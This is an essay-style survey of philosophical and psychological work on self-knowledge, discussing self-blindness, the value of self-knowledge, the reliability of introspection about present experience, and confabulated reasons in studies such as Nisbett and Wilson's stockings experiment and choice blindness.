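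Byrne and Paul also ask why George should count as having self-knowledge rather than as having learned to fake it. Parrott defends Shoemaker by arguing that George reasons from what he takes to be true about the weather to what he should say about himself, so he isn't faking. This is the transparency method, and if Byrne is right that people gain knowledge by using it, then George knows what he believes. The argument would then show that anyone who is rational and has the concept of belief *can* find out many of their beliefs. But they need not do so to be rational.

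It also wouldn't follow that there is no inner sense. People with red-green colour blindness use other cues so effectively that most don't realise they have it until someone tests them, and nobody described the condition until 1798. Their success doesn't show that other people lack red-green colour vision. Ordinary people might have an inner sense, with George's way of reasoning as a backup. *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore’s Paradox* (2003), which defends inner sense, makes the related objection that Shoemaker conflates self-knowledge with introspective awareness. George might know what he believes without being introspectively aware of it.

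Parrott is inclined to agree that nobody could be self-blind, but he thinks the explanation may lie in what it takes to be rational rather than in the nature of belief. Armstrong, who held that the brain scans its own states, could say much the same. Gertler suggests that on Armstrong's view, nobody would count as rational unless their scanner worked properly.

Other philosophers argue directly from Moore's sentence that it is irrational to believe something while also believing that one doesn't believe it. Anyone who believed "It will rain, but I don't believe that it will" would be mistaken, because in believing it she would believe that it will rain. So it may seem obviously irrational to believe the sentence, and therefore irrational to hold both beliefs. Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, suspects that this argument relies on treating belief like assertion.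 It would be silly to announce "It will rain, but I won't say so", because people can choose what they say and can see that saying this would make it false. But they don't choose their beliefs in that way, because they form beliefs by considering whether something is true.

Barnett imagines Sylvie, who knows that an oracle has always been right. The oracle tells her that she won't, just now, come to believe any new conjunction, meaning any claim of the form "A and B". Sylvie has excellent reason to believe that the oracle made this prediction and that the prediction is true, but the conjunction of these two claims will be false as soon as she believes it. Barnett thinks she should believe it anyway, if only for a moment. By the same reasoning, a self-blind woman with good evidence of rain and misleading evidence about whether she believes it is raining could rationally believe Moore's sentence.

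The example is strange enough that many people will have no firm opinion about it, but Barnett's argument doesn't depend on their agreeing with him. If Sylvie can rationally believe each half of the conjunction while refusing to believe the whole, then so can the self-blind woman, and she can be rational while being wrong about what she believes. If rationality instead makes conflicting demands on Sylvie, it may do the same to the self-blind woman, and her evidence may require her mistake about herself.

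Even if Shoemaker were right about George, we would learn little about ordinary self-ignorance, because George has no first-person access to *any* of his beliefs. As Parrott notes, everyone lacks such access to some of their beliefs some of the time.

A parallel argument concerns moral responsibility. The philosopher John Doris rejects the view that people act responsibly only if they know their reasons for acting. He argues that unconscious influences are so common that, if this view were right, we could seldom be confident that anyone was responsible for anything. *Self-Knowledge and Its Limits*, a review of his book and Cassam's, replies that whether this follows depends on how much people don't know and how accurate their self-knowledge has to be. For example, people name the colour of red ink faster when it spells "red" than when it spells "blue". Someone unaware of this effect still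 knows that she is naming the colour because the experimenter asked her to.

### The high road

Cassam calls an argument for the value of self-knowledge "high road" if it makes self-knowledge necessary for some lofty ideal, such as authenticity, or being true to oneself. His example is a fastidious teenager called Woody who drops popcorn on the cinema floor because his friends do, cringing inwardly. To be authentic, Woody has to stop pretending, but he doesn't have to know that he is fastidious. If anything, he needs some self-knowledge to pretend.

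The philosophers Simon Feldman and Allan Hazlett go further and argue that self-knowledge can get in the way of authenticity, if authenticity means spontaneity. They imagine two versions of Sam, who has had an affair with a visiting speaker, Grace, and is wondering whether to join her at her villa. One Sam examines his feelings, concludes that he is in love with Grace, and goes for that reason. The other goes without examining his feelings. Feldman and Hazlett find the second Sam more authentic because he is thinking about Grace rather than himself.

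Cassam replies that if Sam is normally cautious, rushing off to Greece is out of character and so, in one sense, not authentic. He also thinks romance is a special case. If Sam were deciding whether to give up philosophy for investment banking, nobody would think a snap decision more authentic than one he had thought through. A simpler problem with the example is that the two Sams differ in more than what they know. Self-conscious Sam seems unromantic because he uses his feelings as a premise in deciding to go. A third Sam could know that he loves Grace and still go because of her, without reasoning that way.

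Another ideal is a unified life, whose parts make sense together. A man tempted by a barely legal tax scheme may think "I don't do that sort of thing" and pay the full amount. But he could also pay because he thinks the scheme is wrong, without considering how it would fit the rest of his life. Cassam allows that knowing one's values can *help* one live consistently. He isn't sure how much, since people find it hard to think honestly about themselves, and the man may do better to ask whether the scheme is wrong than whether it is in character.

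### The low road

Cassam prefers a "low road" account, on which self-knowledge is valuable because it tends to make people's lives go better. Suppose a woman is unhappy because nobody takes her seriously, and she can't see why. When she realises that she is unassertive, she takes a course, and things improve. The realisation was useful because she acted on it. If she had already been assertive enough, a false belief that she wasn't might have led her to take the same course and made her life worse. Cassam thinks knowledge is also better than a lucky true belief, because people can rely on it when they make decisions.

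He accepts that the search for self-knowledge can do more harm than good, and that some truths are better not pursued. Self-knowledge doesn't always make people behave better, either, because its effect on their conduct depends on what they value. Cassam says that unkindness is morally worse in someone who believes he is kind. Gertler answers that a man who knows he is unkind and is proud of it is at least as bad.

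People may also benefit from thinking somewhat better of themselves than the facts warrant. Cassam accepts that such illusions can make people happier or encourage them to improve. Citing 2004 work by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Elizabeth Dunn, he says that only moderate illusions are beneficial and that extreme ones can easily do harm. He gives no figures, so it is hard to know what counts as moderate. His claim that self-knowledge usually does more good than mild self-ignorance rests mainly on the example of the unassertive woman.

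Claims that inflated opinions of oneself are beneficial are difficult to test. A man who rates himself highly may simply be good at his job, so researchers need an independent measure of his ability before they can call his opinion inflated. If people with inflated opinions of themselves turn out to be happier, happiness may have inflated their opinions. And thinking well of oneself might be good for a person whether or not the opinion is accurate, in which case the benefit doesn't come from the inaccuracy.

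### Whether self-knowledge is good in itself

Cassam denies that self-knowledge has intrinsic value, meaning value that doesn't depend on what it leads to. One of his reasons is that it makes sense to ask why self-knowledge is valuable, but not why well-being is. This isn't a very good test, because it also makes sense to ask why friendship is valuable, and most people would say that friendship is good for its own sake as well as useful.

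Schwitzgebel (2015), in *The Intrinsic Value of Self-Knowledge*, agrees with Cassam that people can be rational, authentic and unified without much self-knowledge, but gives three other arguments for its intrinsic value. The first is a thought experiment in which people lose much of their self-knowledge but stay just as happy. Schwitzgebel thinks something valuable would be lost. He would want aliens on the far side of the galaxy, whom we will never meet, to have self-knowledge, but he doesn't care how much iron is in their planet's core. He admits that such cases are hard to imagine in detail, and that someone content with happy, self-ignorant aliens may just have different values.

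His second argument has two premises:

1. Knowing the minds of one's friends and family is intrinsically valuable.
2. Knowing one's own mind is similar enough that it would be odd to treat it differently.

Cassam could reject the first premise, but Schwitzgebel suspects that Cassam would then have to say that only pleasure is good in itself, which few philosophers believe. The second premise seems easier to resist. Knowing what a friend feels may be valuable because it is part of caring about her, and it isn't obvious that people need to care about themselves in the same way.

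The third argument depends on what self-knowledge is:

1. To know a psychological fact about oneself is to have certain dispositions or capacities.
2. Those dispositions are intrinsically valuable.
3. So self-knowledge is intrinsically valuable, since it is the same thing.

For example, a man who knows that he is angry can say so, isn't surprised to find himself making fists, and doesn't phone someone he needs to stay calm with. Schwitzgebel concedes that this complicates his first argument, because the man couldn't lose his self-knowledge and keep these dispositions. The second premise is also doubtful. Not phoning is a good idea mainly because it prevents a quarrel, and Cassam already accepts that kind of value.

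Schwitzgebel and Cassam agree that people know little about their own values and moral character. Schwitzgebel calls this a disaster, partly because he thinks self-knowledge is among the most valuable things in human life, and partly because people who don't know what makes them happy make terrible decisions. Cassam could accept the second reason and still hold his "low road" view, which explains the value of self-knowledge by its practical benefits.

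## Mistakes about present experience

A woman who is wrong about her values, or unsure whether she wants another child, may still seem to know what she is feeling right now. Even philosophers who doubted that the outside world exists have mostly not doubted their knowledge of their present experience.

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that most people make large and lasting mistakes about basic features of their present phenomenology (what their experience is like for them), even when they reflect on it calmly and carefully. He still considers introspection necessary for a full life and for a science of the mind, and doesn't want people to give it up.

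One objection is that such mistakes are impossible because nobody can be wrong about how things seem to them. Schwitzgebel replies that "seems" has two meanings. "It seems to me that the Democrats will lose" expresses a cautious opinion rather than describing an experience. "The top line seems longer", which someone might say of what she knows is an illusion, does describe an experience, and people can get such descriptions wrong. If a viewer hears that one line of a perfect cross may look longer than the other, she may hesitate, change her mind, or report an illusion only because she expects one.

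### What an emotion feels like

Schwitzgebel asks whether joy always feels much the same, or is sometimes a thrill and sometimes a feeling in the gut. The psychologist William James seems to have held that feeling an emotion is just feeling changes in one's body, but most people think there can be more to it. Buddhists sometimes say that emotional feelings pass in a few moments, while Schwitzgebel's English-speaking friends more often say that they last. These claims are about emotional experience in general, so they can't all be true unless emotions feel very different to different people. Many people could say immediately how many wheels a car has, but can't confidently answer such questions about their own emotions.

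In another of his examples, his wife says he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger, finds none, and says so. He thinks he is usually wrong on these occasions, and that his wife reads his face better than he introspects.

Her reading of his face is an independent check on whether he is angry, and a psychologist could add others, such as his heart rate. But he might be angry without feeling angry, in which case his report about his experience would be true. Schwitzgebel doubts that this explains every such case, and he is probably right. Still, it is hard to think of a measure of *felt* anger that doesn't depend at some point on what people say they feel.

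Bayne suggests in *Introspective Insecurity* that some questions about emotion have no clear answer. People have separate words for boredom, anxiety and irritation, so they expect three separate feelings. If the feelings overlap, a man who can't say which one he has may be fully aware of what he feels but lack a word that fits it. This explains well why he can't choose between "bored" and "irritated". It explains less well why people disagree about whether emotional experience is entirely bodily, since that question doesn't depend on dividing up the emotions correctly.

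### How much people see clearly

When Schwitzgebel asks people how much of a desk they see clearly at any one moment, most say it is a fairly large area, perhaps a square foot. But the eye picks out shape and colour precisely only within one or two degrees of the point it is looking at, an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Dennett suggested a way for people to test this on themselves:

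1. Draw a card from an ordinary pack without looking at it.
2. Fix your eyes on a point straight ahead, and hold the card out at arm's length to one side, just beyond where you can see it.
3. Without moving your eyes, slowly bring the card round towards the point you are looking at.
4. Notice how close it has to be before you can tell its colour, then its suit, then its value.

Most people are surprised by how close to the center of their vision a playing card must be before they can identify it. They often can't tell a jack from a queen even when the card is almost directly in front of them.

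The card is an independent check on what people can *see*, which may differ from what their visual experience is like. Someone who knows her desk well might experience all of it as sharp because her memory fills in what her eyes miss. Schwitzgebel therefore suggests a second exercise, in which a person lets her eyes move naturally over a book cover while she attends to how the parts she isn't looking at appear. Most people he has guided through these exercises conclude that only a tiny, moving area is clear and that they were wrong before.

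Unless their experience changed in the meantime, they can't have been right both times. Schwitzgebel admits that he may have talked them into a mistake, but says this would support his conclusion just as well, because he and they would have introspected patiently and sincerely and still been badly wrong.

He thinks the first answer comes from the way people check. A woman wonders whether the stapler looks clear, looks at it, and finds that it does. She does the same with the pen and the wood grain, and concludes that they all look clear at once. She is like someone who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door.

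If so, her access to her experience may not be at fault. Spener (2021), in *Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception*, distinguishes introspective access, the capacity to be aware of one's own mental states, from introspective method, a way of using that capacity to investigate the mind. The woman at the desk could be right about every item as she looks at it and still be using a bad method. Bayne similarly separates direct judgements, such as "this card looks blurred to me now", from indirect ones, which generalise over many moments. He points out that the exercises discredit an indirect judgement only if we trust the direct ones people make while doing them.

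This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the exercises against introspection as a whole. But the woman was trying to describe her experience as she had it, and she didn't know she was generalising. If people can't tell when they are generalising instead of reporting, it helps little that their direct judgements are sound.

### Whether thinking has a feel of its own

Schwitzgebel asks readers to think of the Prince of Wales, set aside any picture of him and any words that came to mind, and consider whether any experience of the thought remains. Some people say it does, and that thinking has its own phenomenology. Others find only images, inner speech and feelings such as confidence or familiarity.

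In 2002, David Chalmers and David Hoy ran a summer seminar for professional philosophers of mind in Santa Cruz, California, and spent a week of it mainly on whether thought has a distinctive phenomenology. In a poll at the end of the week, 17 participants said that it does and eight said that it doesn't. Psychologists and philosophers had been arguing about this for a century or more.

Unless the two groups' experiences really differed, several experts were wrong about something that was happening to them as they discussed it. If thinking has its own feel, people presumably experience it all day long, yet the eight looked for it for a week without finding it. If it doesn't, the 17 believed in a kind of experience that doesn't exist.

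This case has the weakest independent check of the three. If the groups differed so much, we might expect some difference in how they reason or behave, but Bayne says there doesn't appear to be one. That makes it less likely that both groups were right, but we can't tell from this which was wrong.

Bayne thinks the dispute may be largely verbal, with one side applying "phenomenal consciousness" only to experiences that resemble sensations and the other using it more broadly. Schwitzgebel accepts an explanation like this for a smaller disagreement among the eight, some of whom said thought has no phenomenology while others said it consists entirely of images. He doesn't accept it for the main dispute because, when he tries the exercise himself, he understands the question but still finds the answer hard to make out. The verbal explanation would be more convincing if someone had stated the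 question in terms that both sides accepted and found that they then agreed.

### The two arguments

Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, find two arguments in these cases. The first is about what people can't describe:

1. If introspection were reliable, people could make detailed and correct judgements about their present experience.
2. They usually can't.
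3. So introspection is unreliable.

The second is about disagreement:

1. People on both sides of the dispute about thought rely on careful introspection.
2. If introspection were reliable, they would come to agree about something so basic.
3. They haven't.
4. So introspection is unreliable.

The first premise of the argument about description is open to question. Schwitzgebel notes that a program for quoting share prices isn't unreliable just because it can't forecast the weather, and that introspection may likewise not be suited to questions about the structure of joy. He replies that people confidently answer such questions, apparently in the same way as they report a pain or a patch of red. If reports of pain count as introspection, he sees no principled reason to exclude answers about joy.

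Both arguments also depend on generalising from a few cases to introspection as a whole. Schwitzgebel says that generalising only from easy cases, such as a vivid pain, "rigs the game". Bayne replies that generalising only from hard cases rigs it too. He adds that if a mismatch between what people say they experience and what they can make out counts against their reports, a match should count in their favour, and that matches are far more common.

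Bayne and Spener have proposed a reason why some cases are easy. When a man looks at a tomato and judges that he is having an experience of something red, he is also inclined to judge that there is a red tomato in front of him. They call his judgement about his experience "scaffolded". If he only imagines a tomato, he has no such inclination, and his judgement about his mental image is "freestanding". Bayne thinks scaffolded judgements are usually more secure because people can check them against their judgements about the world.

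The distinction fits the evidence well, but Schwitzgebel can explain the same pattern in a way that gives introspection less credit. He knows his burrito has cheese in it, and suspects that he partly infers from this that he must be having a "cheesy" taste experience. If people reach their scaffolded judgements this way, they may be right about their experience of the tomato mainly because they are right about the tomato. The easy cases would then be weak evidence of how well people can observe experience itself.

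### Whether people differ, misdescribe or overlook

Schwitzgebel doubts that people's experiences differ enough for everyone in these disputes to be right. Human feet vary in shape but share the same basic structure, and he thinks two people with nearly identical eyes and behaviour are unlikely to have entirely different kinds of visual experience. Mental imagery may be an exception. Bayne cites the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who suggests that what people see when they picture their own house depends on whether they imagine walking up to it, selling it or repairing it. Two people might then give different reports simply because they pictured their houses for different purposes.

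Perhaps, instead, people's experiences are similar until they introspect, and introspecting changes those experiences in different ways. Everyone's report might then be true of their experience while introspecting, but people would know little about their experiences the rest of the time. Those who changed their minds about the desk would also be wrong to think they had made a mistake.

Giustina and Kriegel think people make mistakes about their present experience by misapplying concepts. They distinguish being aware of one's hunger, which takes no concepts, from being aware *that* one is hungry, which requires classifying the feeling as hunger. A dental patient with an anaesthetised tooth may take the pressure of the drill for a dull pain and later realise that it was only pressure. The sensation needn't have changed, and he was aware of it throughout, but at first he misclassified it. Giustina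 and Kriegel challenge critics to find an introspective mistake that is better explained by a failure of awareness than by a misapplied concept.

That may be hard to do. But the patient still believed he was in pain when he wasn't, and a person can't have beliefs about her experience without classifying it. If Giustina and Kriegel are right, people are always aware of their experiences in a way that falls short of knowing anything in particular about them. They also argue that this bare awareness is infallible, but their argument assumes that an experience has its character because of how the person is aware of it.

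Smithies, in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, grants that people often make mistakes about their experience but thinks these mistakes are "basing errors", which are false beliefs that aren't properly based on the evidence the person has. A "brute error", by contrast, is a false belief that the evidence supports, such as a dreamer's belief that he is sitting by a fire. Suppose that at an initiation ceremony someone threatens you with a red-hot poker and then touches your neck with an ice cube. You may believe you feel burning heat when in fact you feel cold. Smithies says this is a basing error, because your sensation of cold justifies you in believing that your neck feels cold, and you have failed to use that justification.

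On Smithies's theory, an experience itself justifies a person in believing that she is having it, so she can never have introspective justification for a false belief about it. Perception, by contrast, can justify a false belief about the world, as when someone hallucinates. Oddly, the theory implies that whichever side is right in the dispute about the feel of thought has justification that the other side lacks, though neither can tell which side has it. Smithies replies that people may be unable to use the justification they have, and that by ordinary standards it may be more reasonable for them to suspend judgement. His defence also relies on rejecting reliabilism, the view that beliefs are justified when people form them reliably.

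Even if Smithies is right, people can be as ignorant of their present experience as Schwitzgebel says. Patients with Anton's syndrome are blind but believe they can see. On Smithies's view, such a patient has justification for believing that he has no visual experience but doesn't use it. This explains what is wrong with his belief, but he still doesn't know that he is blind.

### Training and better interviews

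Schwitzgebel's claim is about people who introspect without special training. Edward Titchener, a leading psychologist around 1900, also thought ordinary introspection was poor, but he believed that training could correct it, as many meditators do. In 2007 Schwitzgebel saw no robust scientific support for this belief, though he mentioned some promising work on meditation.

Most recent studies of training measure awareness of the body, partly because researchers can check some of the answers. The review *From Self-Esteem to Selflessness* describes a study in which two groups did nine months of mindfulness training, a third did three months, and a control group only repeated the tests. The trained participants improved more than the controls at counting their own heartbeats and on a measure of emotional awareness. Those whose counting improved in the first three months tended to gain more emotional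 awareness over the nine months. But the review also cites meta-analyses that found no relationship between meditation and the ability to detect heartbeats, so this study isn't typical.

A larger body of evidence relies on people's own ratings. *Minding the Body* (Treves, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 29 randomised trials of mindfulness training, with 2,191 participants in total, but the outcome was participants' own ratings of their body awareness. Such ratings can't show that introspection has become more accurate, because someone who only grows more confident in her introspection will also rate herself higher. Heartbeat counting is a better test, but it measures how well a person detects an event in her body, so she could count every beat correctly and still be wrong about whether her anger feels entirely bodily.

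People can become more accurate about their own states without getting better at introspection. For example, a participant asked to count her heartbeats can estimate the number from the time that has passed if she knows that a resting heart beats about 70 times a minute. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* raises this problem for experiments on whether people can learn to notice their own mental processes, since participants may just get better at inferring what those processes must be. One remedy it suggests is training unrelated to the process being tested, such as a general meditation course, which would give participants few new facts to infer from.

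Other researchers try to improve the questions. In a micro-phenomenological interview, as *Toward a phenomenology of taking care* describes it, the interviewer asks for a detailed description of one particular experience and avoids asking "why", because people tend to respond with opinions. This might have helped the woman at the desk, who was asked about one moment and answered by combining several. But the interview takes place after the experience. *The lived experience of remembering a ‘good’ interview* acknowledges that people re-enact the experience rather than fully recover it, and that putting it into words may change it.

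*Neurophenomenology revisited* discusses a proposed test of such interviews. Participants briefly see a crowded display and say they experienced all of it, but without help they can report only about four items. An interviewer who hasn't seen the display, and so can't hint at the answers, then tries to help them recall more. If they recall more, the interview has improved their reports of the display. It would still be unclear whether they experienced every item sharply, as they claimed, or took in more than they experienced.

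Experimenters can check reports of mental states more directly by measuring attention. In *People confabulate with high confidence*, a brain-computer interface decoded which of two images, such as a face and a spiral, each participant was attending to. Participants then saw feedback about their choice, which was false on a quarter of the trials, and reported which image they had chosen. When the feedback was false, the researchers counted a report that agreed with the decoder as genuine introspection and one that disagreed as confabulation. People confabulated with high confidence when the internal evidence for their decision was weak. The same design could test whether training makes people harder to mislead, but only about what they attended to, and only if the decoder is accurate.

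There is no comparable measure for what thinking feels like, and practice at introspecting doesn't seem to bring agreement by itself. *The phenomenology of attentional control*, a study in which the researchers introspected together, names conflicting reports on fundamental issues as a main challenge for such work. It recommends that researchers state their theoretical prejudices beforehand and try to set them aside, and that they consider whether some experiences are available only to experts. Appealing to expertise is risky without an independent test of who the experts are, because either side at Santa Cruz could have dismissed the other as inexpert.

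## Mistakes about one's own reasons

People can know what they believe, want or have chosen without knowing why. A man may know that he distrusts his new neighbour, for example, but not realise that the neighbour's accent caused his distrust. A friend who asks him why he distrusts the neighbour may want to know what caused the distrust, or what he thinks justifies it. If he answers that the neighbour never returns borrowed tools, he has given a good reason, and he may sincerely believe it is his own. But it may have had nothing to do with how he came to distrust the neighbour.

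Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements and choices. When someone explains a choice, they said, she considers what would plausibly lead a person to make it and reports that, rather than recalling how she made it. This feels to her like introspection, and her answer may be true, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

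Nisbett and Wilson distinguished mental contents from the processes that produce them, and questioned only people's knowledge of the processes. They accepted that people know more than observers do about their own sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans. Their argument therefore gives little support to Carruthers, whose theory is mainly about current thoughts.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

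In the best-known of their studies, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position had made a difference, nearly everyone said no. In another study, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also favoured the right-hand end.

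The shoppers knew which pair they had chosen, but many didn't know that its position had influenced them. About a quarter would have picked the right-hand pair even if position had made no difference, so some of those who denied its influence were probably right. The results for the whole group show that position mattered, but not which shoppers it influenced.

A study of word associations has the same limitation. The researchers had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things such as a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, and said things like "My mother uses Tide" instead. But about half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, so the reasons some students gave may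 have been at least partly right.

In another experiment, people reversed cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and intolerant. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students said his accent and looks had made them dislike him, when it was mainly their dislike that had put them off his accent and looks.

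People also credit influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it added to the emotional impact.

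### What an observer would have guessed

If people explain their judgements by asking what is plausible, someone who knows nothing about their inner lives should be able to give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application from a woman who wanted to work at a crisis centre. They varied whether she was described as attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Participants rated the applicant in four ways, then said how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who hadn't seen the application guessed these influences.

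The researchers compared the answers using correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative correlation means one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Rating of the applicant | Participants' reports and actual influences | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
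| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants were very accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other ratings, neither group did better than chance. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same theories about what influences people.

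This is a reasonable explanation of the likeability ratings, since the participants made much the same mistakes as people who had only a theory to go on. It is less convincing for intelligence. Most people know that good grades make a person seem clever, so an observer could easily guess their influence. But a participant might also have noticed that the grades impressed her, and her report would then have matched the observer's guess just as well. The match shows only that the same theory could have produced both answers. Similarly, a stranger can guess that a man took his umbrella because it was raining, even if the man himself knows this without guessing.

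The statistics are also open to question. Each correlation compares only five numbers, one for each influence, and each number is an average over many people. If spilling coffee made the applicant more likeable to some readers and less likeable to others, the average effect could be zero even though each reader correctly reported her own reaction. Critics soon objected that the statistical tests were unsuitable, and a reanalysis of the data produced evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

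### Defending the wrong face

Petter Johansson and Lars Hall of Lund University found a way to catch individual people giving false explanations. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the face they found more attractive in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. But for three of the 15 pairs each person saw, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

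The researchers left out two people who saw how the trick worked. The rest noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when the count included switches they said afterwards they had noticed. Switches between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Most people explained a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. In some, people cited features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Other explanations fitted only the original face. For example, someone might praise a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. So at least some people still remembered something about their actual choice.

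Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research, which nobody had followed up. But the two kinds of experiment involve different mistakes. The shoppers were right about which stockings they had chosen, whereas people who accepted the wrong photograph were wrong about what they had chosen as well as why. They presumably knew which face they preferred when they pointed to it, then lost track of it in the next few seconds, while the experimenter was deceiving them.

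People can lose track of an opinion in a similar way. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment in which Goethals and Reckman surveyed high-school students about busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, students who agreed with one another discussed the issue with a well-prepared student who secretly worked for the experimenters and argued the other side. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. When asked to recall their original opinions, they remembered, on average, having opposed it all along. They didn't know that they had changed their minds, though they may have known what they now thought.

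People may have answered as they did about the photographs without being mistaken about their reasons. Someone who is holding a woman's picture and is asked "Why did you choose her?" may describe what is attractive in the picture. "She has nice earrings" may truly be what he likes about her now, even though it can't explain his earlier choice. He might also have noticed the switch and been too polite to mention it, but Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled this out. The interviewers asked increasingly specific questions and finally described the trick, so people had several chances to say they had seen it.

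IAI's *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain* concludes that explanations of the switched faces must be improvised. That seems right, at least where they mention features the original face lacked. True and false explanations sound the same, but this doesn't establish the more radical conclusion, which Johansson and colleagues also consider, that people normally confabulate and we need a special reason to think anyone is telling the truth about why they chose something. A woman who remembers where she left her keys may sound exactly like one who misremembers, and this doesn't show that the first is making it up.

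### The chicken and the shovel

As IAI explains, language depends mainly on the left half of the brain in most people. Surgeons have sometimes cut the main connection between the two halves to treat severe epilepsy. After the surgery, each half still receives what the patient sees on the opposite side and mainly controls the opposite hand, but the halves can share much less information.

In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage patient known as P.S. They briefly showed him a chicken's claw on the right, which reached only his left hemisphere, and a snowy scene on the left, which reached only his right hemisphere. They asked him to point to related pictures in a set he could see in full. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken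 shed.

His left hand probably chose the shovel because of the snow. The hemisphere that produced his answer had no information about the snow, but he gave a sensible explanation at once instead of saying "I don't know". He was right that he had pointed to a shovel but wrong about why.

The case shows that someone can fluently explain his own action without access to its cause and without noticing that anything is missing. It doesn't show how often this happens in people whose hemispheres are connected. P.S. couldn't report the snow because surgery had cut the route the information would normally have taken, so a shopper with an intact brain may be able to report much that P.S. couldn't.

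### Whether the questions were fair

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were bad at choosing them, since most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect. Still, a study of how the position of stockings on a table affects people's choices tells us little about how well people know that they chose a flat for its size. An influence can also be real but minor, so someone who gives a different reason may be naming a more important one.

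The stockings also raise a question about what a reason is. Suppose a shopper looked longest at the last pair, it came to seem slightly sheerer, and she chose it because of that. When she says "It was sheerer", she is wrong about the stockings but right about what persuaded her, although she doesn't know why they looked that way. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the decision process with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This defends the shopper well if she compared how the pairs looked. If she first reached for the last pair and thought about sheerness only when the interviewer asked, her explanation was false on any view of what counts as a reason.

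The timing and wording of the questions may also have encouraged mistakes. The interviewers asked about a choice only after the person had made it, sometimes a few minutes later. Psychologists who ask people to describe their thinking after a task have found substantial forgetting and fabrication. "Why did you choose that one?" also implies there was a reason. A shopper faced with four identical pairs could have said "No reason", but this might have sounded rude or silly. Nisbett and Wilson allow that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also say their results don't rule out that people could be accurate, for example if someone interrupted them during the decision or trained them to pay attention to it.

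A better interview seems to help with choice blindness. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment with the photographs, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people describe how they had chosen. With this help, people noticed 80% of the switches. However, the interview may have worked by fixing the chosen face in their memory, in which case it improved their knowledge of what they had chosen but not necessarily of why.

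Without such help, people have missed switches in many settings. Before their main study, Johansson and colleagues ran three small computer experiments, with 18 to 22 people each. Participants detected 19% of switches between abstract patterns, 32% between women's faces and 37% between men's. In later experiments with jam and tea, people noticed even a switch from cinnamon-apple to bitter grapefruit no more than half the time. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions. The effect therefore probably doesn't depend on something peculiar to faces. These results are evidence that people often fail to notice a switch, but they are much weaker evidence about how accurately people explain choices that nobody has tampered with.

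### Comparing stated weights with choices

Researchers can study such choices by asking people how much each feature of an option mattered to them, and comparing the answers with what they chose. Suppose Nora is looking for a flat and cares only about size, quiet and the kitchen. Each flat has a score from 0 to 10 for each feature. She makes three choices, each between a larger flat and one that is better in some other way:

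| Larger flat's advantage | Other flat's advantage | Nora chooses | What follows about her weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points for size | 3 points for quiet | The larger | 4 × size > 3 × quiet |
| 2 points for size | 3 points for quiet | The quieter | 2 × size < 3 × quiet |
| 1 point for size | 5 points for kitchen | The larger | 1 × size > 5 × kitchen |

If size has a weight of 1, the weight for quiet must be between about 0.67 and 1.33, and the weight for the kitchen must be below 0.2. More choices would narrow these ranges. Real people are not perfectly consistent, so researchers usually assume that Nora is only *more likely* to choose the flat with the higher total value. A common formula for the probability that she chooses flat A over flat B is

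1 / (1 + e^(−b(V_A − V_B)))

where V is a flat's total value (each score multiplied by its weight, then added up) and b measures how consistently she chooses the better flat. A computer then looks for the weights that best explain all her choices.

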